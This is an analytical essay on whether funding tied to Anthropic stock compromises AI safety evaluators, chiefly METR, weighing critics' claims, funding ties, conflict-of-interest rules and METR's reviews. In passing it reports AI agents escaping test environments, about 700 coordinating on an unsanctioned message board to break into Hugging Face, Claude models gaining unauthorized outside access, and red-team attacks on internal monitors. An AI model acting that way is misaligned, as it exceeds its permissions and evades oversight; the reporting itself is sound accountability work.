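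Its opening example has a similar problem. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and the essay uses the drop to illustrate how fragile the watchdogs are, while allowing that a grant cycle may have ended. It does not mention the $36.6 million that Coefficient awarded Redwood in November 2025, seven months before the essay appeared. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, so the new grant would cover more than 12 years at that rate. The drop in 2024 was probably a gap between large grants. It still supports the softness charge in one way, because a group whose income can go from almost nothing to $36.6 million on one funder's decision has good reason to avoid displeasing that funder.

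The essay is more persuasive about groups that don't get funded. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers, asked Coefficient for $1 million and was turned down. In a postmortem he described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." As a rejected applicant he isn't neutral, but Coefficient has itself said that it now looks for gaps in the field, recruits founders and helps them start new groups. A funder that does this can strongly affect which groups exist, but Coefficient would have the same power if Moskovitz and Tuna owned only Facebook shares and no Anthropic stock.

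The essay names no author, so readers can't check the writer's own interests, which is awkward in an essay about disclosure.

### Bass's feedback loop

Kevin Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on September 14, 2026. Bass is an investigative blogger, according to 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), a Chinese article that put the post's views at nearly 6 million. He is openly hostile to what he calls AI doom, and he fears that it will slow American AI until "China wins." His argument combines both charges:

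1. Moskovitz put his Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, where it is now most of the portfolio. It grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months.
2. Good Ventures is the main funder of METR, the Tarbell Center and many related groups, so their budgets depend on the stock.
3. METR therefore cannot afford to report anything that would seriously hurt Anthropic.
4. Tarbell and others spread alarm, which creates demand for evaluators like METR and hype for Anthropic's models.
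5. Anthropic grows, the stock rises, and the groups get more money to spread more alarm, whatever the facts about AI.

The first step is partly right. Bass is right that the stock could enlarge the budgets of safety groups, possibly by a lot, but nobody has confirmed that Good Ventures holds the stake, and "most of the portfolio" looks slightly too strong. Adding $7.7 billion to Forbes' figure of $10 billion for the foundation makes the Anthropic stock about 43 percent of the total, which is still a great deal to have in one company. US private foundations must pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year, so a gain of $7.2 billion would raise the required minimum by about $360 million a year.

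Whether it has done so is less clear, because the couple can spend the money on anything charitable. Global health grants make up about half of Coefficient's planned giving for 2026 and reflect a one-off surge, TNW reported, so the clearest jump in its giving during the stock's rise went to global health rather than AI. Bass also assumes that METR depends on Good Ventures, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* contradicts this and presents METR as the one group that deliberately moved away from that money.

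An actual compromise would have to appear in the third step, and Bass gives no example of one. He claims that METR would suffer if Anthropic failed, and infers from this that METR goes easy on Anthropic. But one harsh report would probably cost METR only a few thousand dollars through its effect on Anthropic's share price. Fear of annoying a donor is more likely to influence METR, but Bass's argument is about the stock.

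On the fourth step, money from the same funders does support journalism about AI. Tarbell pays the salaries of fellows who work in other newsrooms. Its director, Cillian Crosson, said that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy," according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That may be so, but a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will probably run more AI stories even if nobody interferes with the editing. The same article mentions an NBC story that told readers who paid the fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has a tie to an Anthropic investor because Tallinn co-founded it. But it also received $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, so a good part of the money behind the warnings has no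 connection to Anthropic stock.

The coverage also doesn't reliably help Anthropic's side. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, for keeping its own operations "opaque."

Bass cites a strange example of the alarm in Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and whose farewell post drew more than 170 million views. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of gambling with human lives, 爱范儿 reported. After the post spread, Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in calling for AI development to slow down. Altman and Musk run rival companies and have no obvious reason to push up Anthropic's share price. Bass also claims that the alarm grows "independent of objective facts," but he overlooks that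 OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July, which would have alarmed people no matter who owned Anthropic.

The fifth step needs alarm to raise the stock by enough to pay for itself. How much that would take can be worked out roughly:

money returned per dollar of warnings = rise in Anthropic's value per dollar of warnings × share of Anthropic the funder holds × share of the gain spent on warnings

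Even if Moskovitz and Tuna gave away the whole gain on their Anthropic stake and spent all of it on warnings, the loop would sustain itself only if each dollar of warnings added at least $1 to the stake. They own about half of one percent of the company, so each dollar would have to raise Anthropic's value by about $200. If they spent $100 million, Anthropic would have to gain about $20 billion, or about 1.3 percent.

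That isn't absurd, because large companies often gain or lose 1 percent in a day. But Bass gives no evidence that warnings raise the price at all, and they may lower it. Anthropic's prospectus lists apocalyptic risks from AI among its risks for investors. Bass himself expects the alarm to slow American AI, which would presumably lower an American AI company's stock price and reduce the funding for further warnings.

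The founders' pledge could strengthen the loop later. It covers about 7.5 percent of Anthropic, which would bring the philanthropic share to around 8 percent. Even then, if one dollar in 20 of that money paid for warnings, each dollar spent on warnings would have to add $250 to Anthropic's value to fund another dollar of warnings.

Another explanation for the stock's rise is that customers are buying the product. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, mostly criticizes the company but credits it with "impressive revenues."

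Bass adds that Anthropic's failure would cripple or destroy the whole network. The nearest precedent is the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which eliminated about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. The field survived but became more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Losing Anthropic would harm the field more now than it would have in 2022, and much more in a few years if the pledged stock becomes a main source of funding.

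### The alarm charge in conservative outlets

The alarm charge also came from the American right. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner on September 17, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI. How serious the charge is depends largely on what "allies" means. An investor can gain from Anthropic's growth, an employee can gain and also has a boss there, and an old friend of the founders may have no money at stake.

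The Foundation for Freedom Online published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) four days later. The foundation campaigns against what it regards as censorship of online speech, and it collects donations through a page in the name of the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service. The paper describes a "reinforcing system" much like Bass's, in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists, and the resulting fear leads to demands for more evaluators. But the foundation worries mainly about who will control what AI systems say, and less about share prices.

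Its most detailed example is Aviv Ovadya, who runs a foundation on AI and democracy. In 2021 Ovadya suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's account without banning it, such as delaying each post by seven days. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee for a program of ten $100,000 grants on public participation in setting AI rules. This supports the foundation's claim that people are moving from arguments over social media into arguments over AI, but it isn't evidence about Anthropic stock.

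*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, another conservative group, puts Coefficient at the center of a network of Democratic donors and safety groups. The total in its title seems to add $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion pledged, and the pledged amount matches an early estimate of the Anthropic founders' revocable pledge. If so, about 86 percent of the total is money that no safety group has received. The New York Post used the figures in a story about how much AI "doomers" had been spending. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a Pixel Envy blog post, called the Post's account "deceptive even for them."

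The Bull Moose report says that Coefficient has given away $3.9 billion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the total at $336 million, and TNW puts it at $7 billion, about 20 times as much. Some of the difference may come from which years and causes each source counts. The totals may also include grants for things like vaccines, so they can't be quoted as money spent on AI alarm without checking how much went to other causes.

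### Bak-Coleman and the reasonable outsider

The critics' best argument, which doesn't depend on these totals, appears in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The paper, published on November 28, maps the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organizations. The Forum had just released an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. These are outside assessors who get access to a developer much like an employee's. The letter asked companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent." Bak-Coleman, a researcher who is also tracing the field's ties to academia, asked whether the Forum's own members would qualify.

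Bak-Coleman found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, who runs a Forum member called Guidelight, has been a policy adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at a Georgetown University center and a program director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker in the field. Hedley also co-founded another research institute that takes money from effective altruist donors. Bak-Coleman allows exceptions, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, an older digital rights group.

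He calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a "crank" claim, so he has little sympathy for the people he mapped. Still, his conclusion is closer to the softness charge, because he doubts that these groups can provide meaningful oversight. He discloses that he used AI extensively to build the diagrams because he was busy applying for jobs, and he asks readers to report mistakes.

Bak-Coleman takes his test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to write down every detail of a potential conflict, imagine publishing it, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment." An evaluator could therefore do honest work and still fail. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine an oil industry version, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures." He expects few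 people would call such an evaluator independent just because a nonprofit sat between it and the oil companies.

This is a strong argument because an evaluator's main product is a judgment that other people can rely on. If they can't tell whether money affected the judgment, it is less useful to them even when it is correct. US federal judges must similarly step aside from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned." The argument is weaker for a campaign group, since people already expect its case to be one-sided.

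However, the oil comparison is harsher than the facts about Moskovitz justify, because its money seems to come from the oil business itself. A closer comparison would be a software billionaire who owns half of one percent of Shell and funds a group that inspects Shell's rigs. Most people would probably trust that group less than one with no such donor, but more than one that Shell paid. The oil comparison will fit much better if Anthropic's founders and staff become main funders of the evaluators, because their money comes from the company.

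METR's test also requires the outsider to know all the details. Someone who sees only a line from Moskovitz to a charity to an evaluator learns that there is a tie, but not that the stock is perhaps a quarter of the couple's wealth or that Moskovitz has publicly asked Anthropic to slow down. They may also not learn that the evaluator has no written conflict policy. Some of these details would raise their trust and some would lower it. A survey that gave people the full facts about several evaluators would be a better guide than intuitions about oil companies.

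A widely read map makes people trust the groups on it less, and a critic could then use circular reasoning by citing the lower trust as proof that the groups are not independent. The word "reasonable" in METR's policy is meant to prevent this. The standard is what the facts would justify, which may differ from how people feel after criticism on social media.

### How well the replies hold up

The philanthropy that Moskovitz and Tuna lead still gains when Anthropic does well, so Bak-Coleman is right to say that his point is about the structure, whatever any individual did or intended. He expected defenders of the field to reply, as they often do, that the couple gave their stake away.

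A better reply is that hardly anyone else was offering to fund this work. Coefficient published a post called "AI safety and security need more funders." Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that philanthropy can pay for safeguards before governments are ready to, and that the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. In the interview that TNW reported, he said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Government money would not satisfy every critic either, and an evaluator that must也 refuse company and donor money has few obvious sources of funding. The Foundation for Freedom Online objects to METR partly because METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half of its funding from the federal government.

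This explains how the field came to depend on so few donors, and it is a fair defense of groups that took the money years ago. It doesn't excuse a group that has no conflict policy, since writing one takes little effort. The problem also won't improve with time. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10 percent a year, safety groups and other charities would be competing for $37 billion a year in new money. Donors would no longer be scarce, but most of the new ones would have a more direct conflict of interest than Moskovitz does.

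The field's defenders can also point out that its views are older than the stock. Berger joined what became Coefficient more than a decade ago and was at first skeptical of its focus on AI, so that focus predates Anthropic by about five years or more. Some of the critics' own evidence supports this point. Shultz, who writes for the reader-funded newsletter Hard Reset, cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement in effective altruism back to 2008 and found a guest post he wrote in 2010 for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism." Shultz makes a good case from this evidence that Anthropic's leaders play down their connection to the movement, but the age of these ties also limits how much of the field's outlook the stock can explain.

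This nearly settles one part of the alarm charge, because Anthropic stock can't have caused people to start warning about AI before Anthropic existed. The stock could still pay for more people to give such warnings. The reply is much weaker against the softness charge. Nobody had a position on Anthropic before 2021, so there is no earlier record to compare with what the groups say about it now. The friendships might also have made people lenient even without the stock.

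### What tracing money can and cannot prove

A careful map can establish that a payment happened, how large it was, who sat on which board and whether a group has published a conflict policy. Donors and legislators can use these facts to decide what to ask an evaluator before relying on it, and to identify groups that claim more independence than they have.

The published funding maps do not prove that the money caused anything, largely because they would look much the same if it had not. Suppose that a few hundred people became worried about AI in the 2010s. Some got rich and donated, some founded companies, and others founded nonprofits, and they hired, funded and married one another. A map of that community would show many links between investors and evaluators who agreed with each other, even if no investor had bought that agreement.

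Small fields also produce connections by chance. If each of 12 evaluators had ties to 10 organizations that fund it or used to employ its staff, and those 10 were chosen at random from a field of 50, any two evaluators would have about a 92 percent chance of sharing at least one. About 61 of the 66 possible pairs would be connected, and a diagram of them would look like a web even though nobody had planned it. Real ties aren't random, so this doesn't explain away any particular link, but it does mean that a dense diagram is weak evidence of coordination in a field this small.

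The most serious omission is a comparison group. Tracing the money of organizations already under suspicion can show who funds them, but not whether the funding affects their judgment. Testing that would require comparing them with groups that do similar work without such funding, to see whether those groups judge Anthropic more harshly. Bak-Coleman's map may offer a start, since he treats the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception to the pattern. If the Center and the other Forum members criticized the same company practices equally hard, the funding would explain little about what they say. If the Center were consistently tougher on Anthropic, the critics would have their first real evidence of an effect, although one group with a different history could differ for many reasons.

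## The case of METR, an evaluator accused of depending on Anthropic's backers

METR is the best-documented case because it publishes an account of its funding and long reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. Some of its donors have financial ties to Anthropic, but the link between the stock and METR's budget seems too indirect to matter much. Its reliance on Anthropic for access, and the prospect of jobs there, look like more serious conflicts of interest. METR's reviews have become more critical of Anthropic's evidence over time, though METR still agrees in the latest ones that the risk was low.

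METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization in December 2023. It studies what AI models can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company as embedded evaluators. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their reports.

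### What Gyges alleges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators such as METR, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Gyges called the comparison a "malicious lie." Bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can remove METR's evaluators at any time. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

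Gyges's case against METR's independence starts with METR's free use of AI models. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units of text that the companies bill for. Gyges thinks METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, but is sure it never would.

The second complaint is about friendships. METR disclosed that its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges's comparison with an accountant relies on cases such as having lived with or dated the people being audited. METR's phrase could mean anything from eating lunch together to being married, so readers can't tell how well the comparison fits.

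Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the tacit understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Several prominent METR employees also used to hold senior roles at Coefficient.

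Gyges wants METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This seems like a good idea even if most of the accusation is wrong, because METR could then cite an outside judgment of its independence.

The essay also calls METR complicit for not correcting the banking comparison. METR had disclaimed such a role well before Amodei made the comparison. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability," and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots. METR has much deeper access now, so a new statement about what its embedded staff can and can't do would help.

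### Where METR's money comes from

METR says that it runs on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Bass was therefore wrong, at least literally, to say that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll."

METR says on its donation page, *Why donate?*, that it does not accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." The phrase "at the direction of" should also cover money that an Anthropic employee recommends from a donor-advised fund, and any company match that follows the employee's gift. METR earlier accepted some donations from lab staff, and the policy it described to Transformer in March 2026 was narrower than the current one.

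METR's list of donors includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. It does not name Coefficient, Good Ventures or RAND, though it ends with "many others." If Gyges is right about the $10 million, METR should name RAND, since readers looking for indirect money from Coefficient would learn more from that name than from most of those listed.

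Several indirect ties to Anthropic stock remain:

- The RAND money, if it came from Coefficient, leads back to Moskovitz and Tuna.
- METR receives grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn gives through that fund.
- Longview Philanthropy contributes pooled money, and METR's list does not show who put it into the pool or what they own.
- Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement at the time.
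- Jane Street bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX sold in 2024, so people who made their money there may have gained from the stock.

The last two have attracted much less attention than Coefficient, perhaps because critics mostly look for ties to effective altruism. None of these ties shows how much Anthropic stock the donors hold today.

METR can probably afford to lose any one of these donors. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates* for August 2026, and the $10 million from RAND is about 14 percent of that. Perhaps a quarter of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth is in Anthropic. If Coefficient gave METR another $10 million and scaled the grant with that wealth, a harsh report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 0.1 percent would cost METR $2,500 (10,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.001). Even if all $71 million came from donors with a quarter of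 their wealth in Anthropic, the same drop would cost METR less than $18,000.

The free tokens are harder to dismiss. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and making METR pay Anthropic for that would do little good. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, where they replace money it would otherwise have to raise. METR calls the tokens "significant" in its funding account but gives no dollar figure there, and it should publish one.

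METR gets access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so the tokens give it little reason to prefer Anthropic to a rival. The tokens do give METR some reason to stay on good terms with all of these companies.

### How METR has judged Anthropic

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report was friendly. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

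By May 2026 METR was less satisfied. Anthropic had argued in its risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR later updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and explained what had changed, but kept that verdict.

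The review of October 20 was harsher still. Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

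It would be odd for an evaluator influenced by Anthropic's stock to publish this a month before the company's record listing. METR had agreed to the review before the new terms for embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let METR publish without redactions. The main limitation is that the review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

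A critic could answer that METR was lenient about the result, even though it was tough on the method. Mowshowitz summed up the review in a heading as questioning the methodology while affirming that risk was low, and many people will remember only the affirmation, which helps Anthropic a lot. But an assurance that depends on a model's limited abilities stops applying as models improve, so METR gave Anthropic much less than a general endorsement of its safety work.

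### The November assessment

Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees more than eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

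METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Scores on the main benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

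Part of this was embarrassing for Anthropic. Its public August report had described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

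On the same day, METR published a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

AP (2026) led with the figure that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast. This is weak evidence against the charge that METR is soft on Anthropic, because the news could both alarm the public and please investors. The findings about the threshold and the August report are better evidence. They suggest that Anthropic presented its situation as safer than its private numbers justified, and it is hard to see how the company or its shareholders would gain from such findings.

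Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic's explanation may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence shows. Conflicts of interest therefore matter more here than in a report whose data anyone could analyze.

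METR became more critical between February and November 2026, while Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled. If the stock were making METR softer, one would expect it to have become less critical. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also became more capable and METR got better access, and either change could explain the harsher tone.

### How METR has treated OpenAI

If METR were biased toward Anthropic, it might evaluate Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI, whose stock matters less to the funders in question. METR has done some very similar work at both companies.

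| Kind of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on internal monitoring systems | One METR employee spent three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities (March 2026) | One METR and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks and found a number of new vulnerabilities (October 2026) |
| Evaluation before a model's release | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
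| Break-ins by the company's models | Anthropic published its own assessment (September 2026) | METR published an independent investigation (August 2026) |
| Reviews of safety reports or methods on METR's list of updates | Five (October 2025 to November 2026) | One (October 2025) |

The tests of monitoring systems are the most comparable. METR tested Anthropic seven months earlier and described the results in almost the same terms. The reviews in the last row are less comparable because Anthropic publishes risk reports and asks METR to review them, which gives METR more chances to criticize it. Counting harsh sentences would therefore make METR look tougher on Anthropic than it is.

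The handling of the break-ins looks more favorable to Anthropic. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, later submitted testimony about it to the US Senate. Claude models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents, but the detailed account of those came from Anthropic itself, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

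Still, METR's involvement seems to have made a difference there. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed and found the fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Favoritism is easier to spot in a joint assessment like this than in separate reports, because METR has to examine the same kind of risk at each company over the same period.

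Some critics think METR has the opposite bias. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post about METR's brief on GPT-5.6 Sol, argues that METR presented a familiar problem as new to justify getting deeper access. That incentive is real, since an evaluator that finds nothing worrying has a harder time asking for more access. But it has nothing to do with who owns Anthropic, and it applies just as much at OpenAI, which named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026.

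### The rules on equity, jobs and donors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence means they "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially. Nothing in METR's funding account suggests that it owns Anthropic shares, but the equity rule doesn't cover shares held by an evaluator's donors.

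METR's income from donors with some Anthropic stock looks like a minor conflict of interest compared with Anthropic's arrangement with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic itself said that the money for such work should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

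The AI Evaluator Forum, the association to which METR belongs, has a more detailed standard called AEF-1. Some people involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to it in reply to his first post on the Forum. The standard, which is about 19 pages long, bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, organizationally or financially, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

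In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) calls the standard "Swiss cheese" and complains that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. His best example comes from METR's November assessment, when one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist question covers only whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer "No."

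METR disclosed the job talks anyway, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. It deserves credit for that, and its practice is stricter than the checklist. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason not to annoy it, and so much of the evidence is redacted that readers can't easily check whether this affected the result.

The checklist also leaves out jobs that people recently left. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention this. This tie is to OpenAI, so not all of METR's employment ties are to Anthropic.

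Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If he is right, METR could satisfy every item on the checklist without mentioning that Tallinn invested in Anthropic. This gap is real but hard to close, because METR may not know what its donors own, and the managers of a pooled fund may not know either. On medical journals' standard disclosure form, authors report their own grants and shares but not what their grantmakers hold, so Bak-Coleman is asking for more than is usual in medicine.

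A limited version of his proposal would be practical. METR could ask every donor that supplies more than, say, 5 percent of its budget whether it holds stock in a company that METR evaluates. It could then publish the answers and list the donors that declined to give one. This would take METR little effort and replace a lot of guesswork about Good Ventures, RAND and Longview.

### Donors' stock against jobs, access and friendships

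Jobs probably create a stronger incentive than donors' stock does, because the gain goes to the person doing the evaluation. Bak-Coleman imagines a company offering an evaluator four times their current salary. If that salary is $200,000, the job is worth an extra $600,000 a year, before any stock. A critical finding that lowered the chance of an offer by one percentage point would cost the evaluator an expected $6,000 a year. The same finding might cost METR $2,500 by lowering Anthropic's share price and therefore the value of a $10 million grant. That is about $71 for each of METR's 35 employees. These numbers are rough, but the gap is large enough that even big errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion.

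The value of METR's access is harder to estimate in money. Without access, METR could not have compared Anthropic's private estimates with its public ones, and would lose much of what distinguishes it from other evaluators. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 has no way to deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Gyges expects METR's staff to "play nice" for this reason.

METR has not been especially nice to Anthropic so far, and Anthropic has not stopped working with it. Dropping METR soon after a critical report would also look terrible, particularly since Amodei has used METR's presence as evidence that Anthropic can be held to its commitments. This protects METR somewhat, but that protection depends on public attention. Anthropic could punish METR more quietly by redacting more or giving it less useful data, and outsiders would probably not notice.

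Friendships may matter as much as access, and there is even less evidence about them. They could make METR's staff more willing to believe what people at Anthropic tell them, even if no one is thinking about money. A separate review of the evidence by someone without these ties would partly address this. METR's work at OpenAI with a Redwood employee doesn't provide such a review, because Redwood belongs to the same small community and depends heavily on Coefficient.

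The problem with jobs is easier to fix. US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they have recently supervised until a year after they leave the government, a precedent Amodei didn't mention. METR could adopt a similar rule for its embedded staff, and Anthropic could agree not to recruit them during that year. This would probably make hiring harder for METR, since some people join evaluators partly to improve their chances of a job at a frontier developer, but those people also have the worst conflict of interest.

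## Do groups with AI-linked money take positions against the companies?

Some groups whose funders hold Anthropic stock opposed the company over a California bill in 2024 and over its own draft federal bill in 2026. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group that had relied heavily on one of those funders organized a public statement calling the company unsafe. This is fairly good evidence that the stock has not kept these groups from criticizing Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because a group that never got funded has left no record to examine.

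### How much a position against interest proves

A group takes a position against interest when it publicly backs something that would hurt the company whose stock its funder holds. This is stronger evidence of independence when a compromised group would be less likely to do the same. Suppose 80 percent of independent groups would support a certain bill, and a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular group is independent. If the bill is weak or sure to fail, perhaps 60 percent of compromised groups would support it too, because they would look independent without hurting the company. Seeing the group support the bill should then raise the reader's estimate only to 57 percent. If the bill would really hurt the company and might pass, perhaps only 20 percent of compromised groups would support it, and the estimate should rise to 80 percent.

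These percentages are made up, but the gap between the two results shows why simply counting disagreements would mislead. A dispute is also informative only if the company and the group wanted different things and outsiders know who funds the group. The count below leaves out Encode, an advocacy group that took part in all four disputes, because the published accounts of its fights with Anthropic don't establish who funds it.

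### Three disputes from 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) co-sponsored it in 2024. Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly half of CAIS's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023, and Moskovitz and Tuna had not yet moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so the money and the timing fit the softness charge well. (The political arm is legally separate from CAIS and may have had other donors.)

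Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic opposed the bill. That is roughly right for July 2024, when the company asked lawmakers to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of its requests. In August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

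Anthropic's defenders say the company was trying to weaken the bill enough that it could become law. Even if they are right, a group eager to please Anthropic is unlikely to have sponsored the stronger version. The bill also reached the governor's desk, so sponsoring it was more than symbolic.

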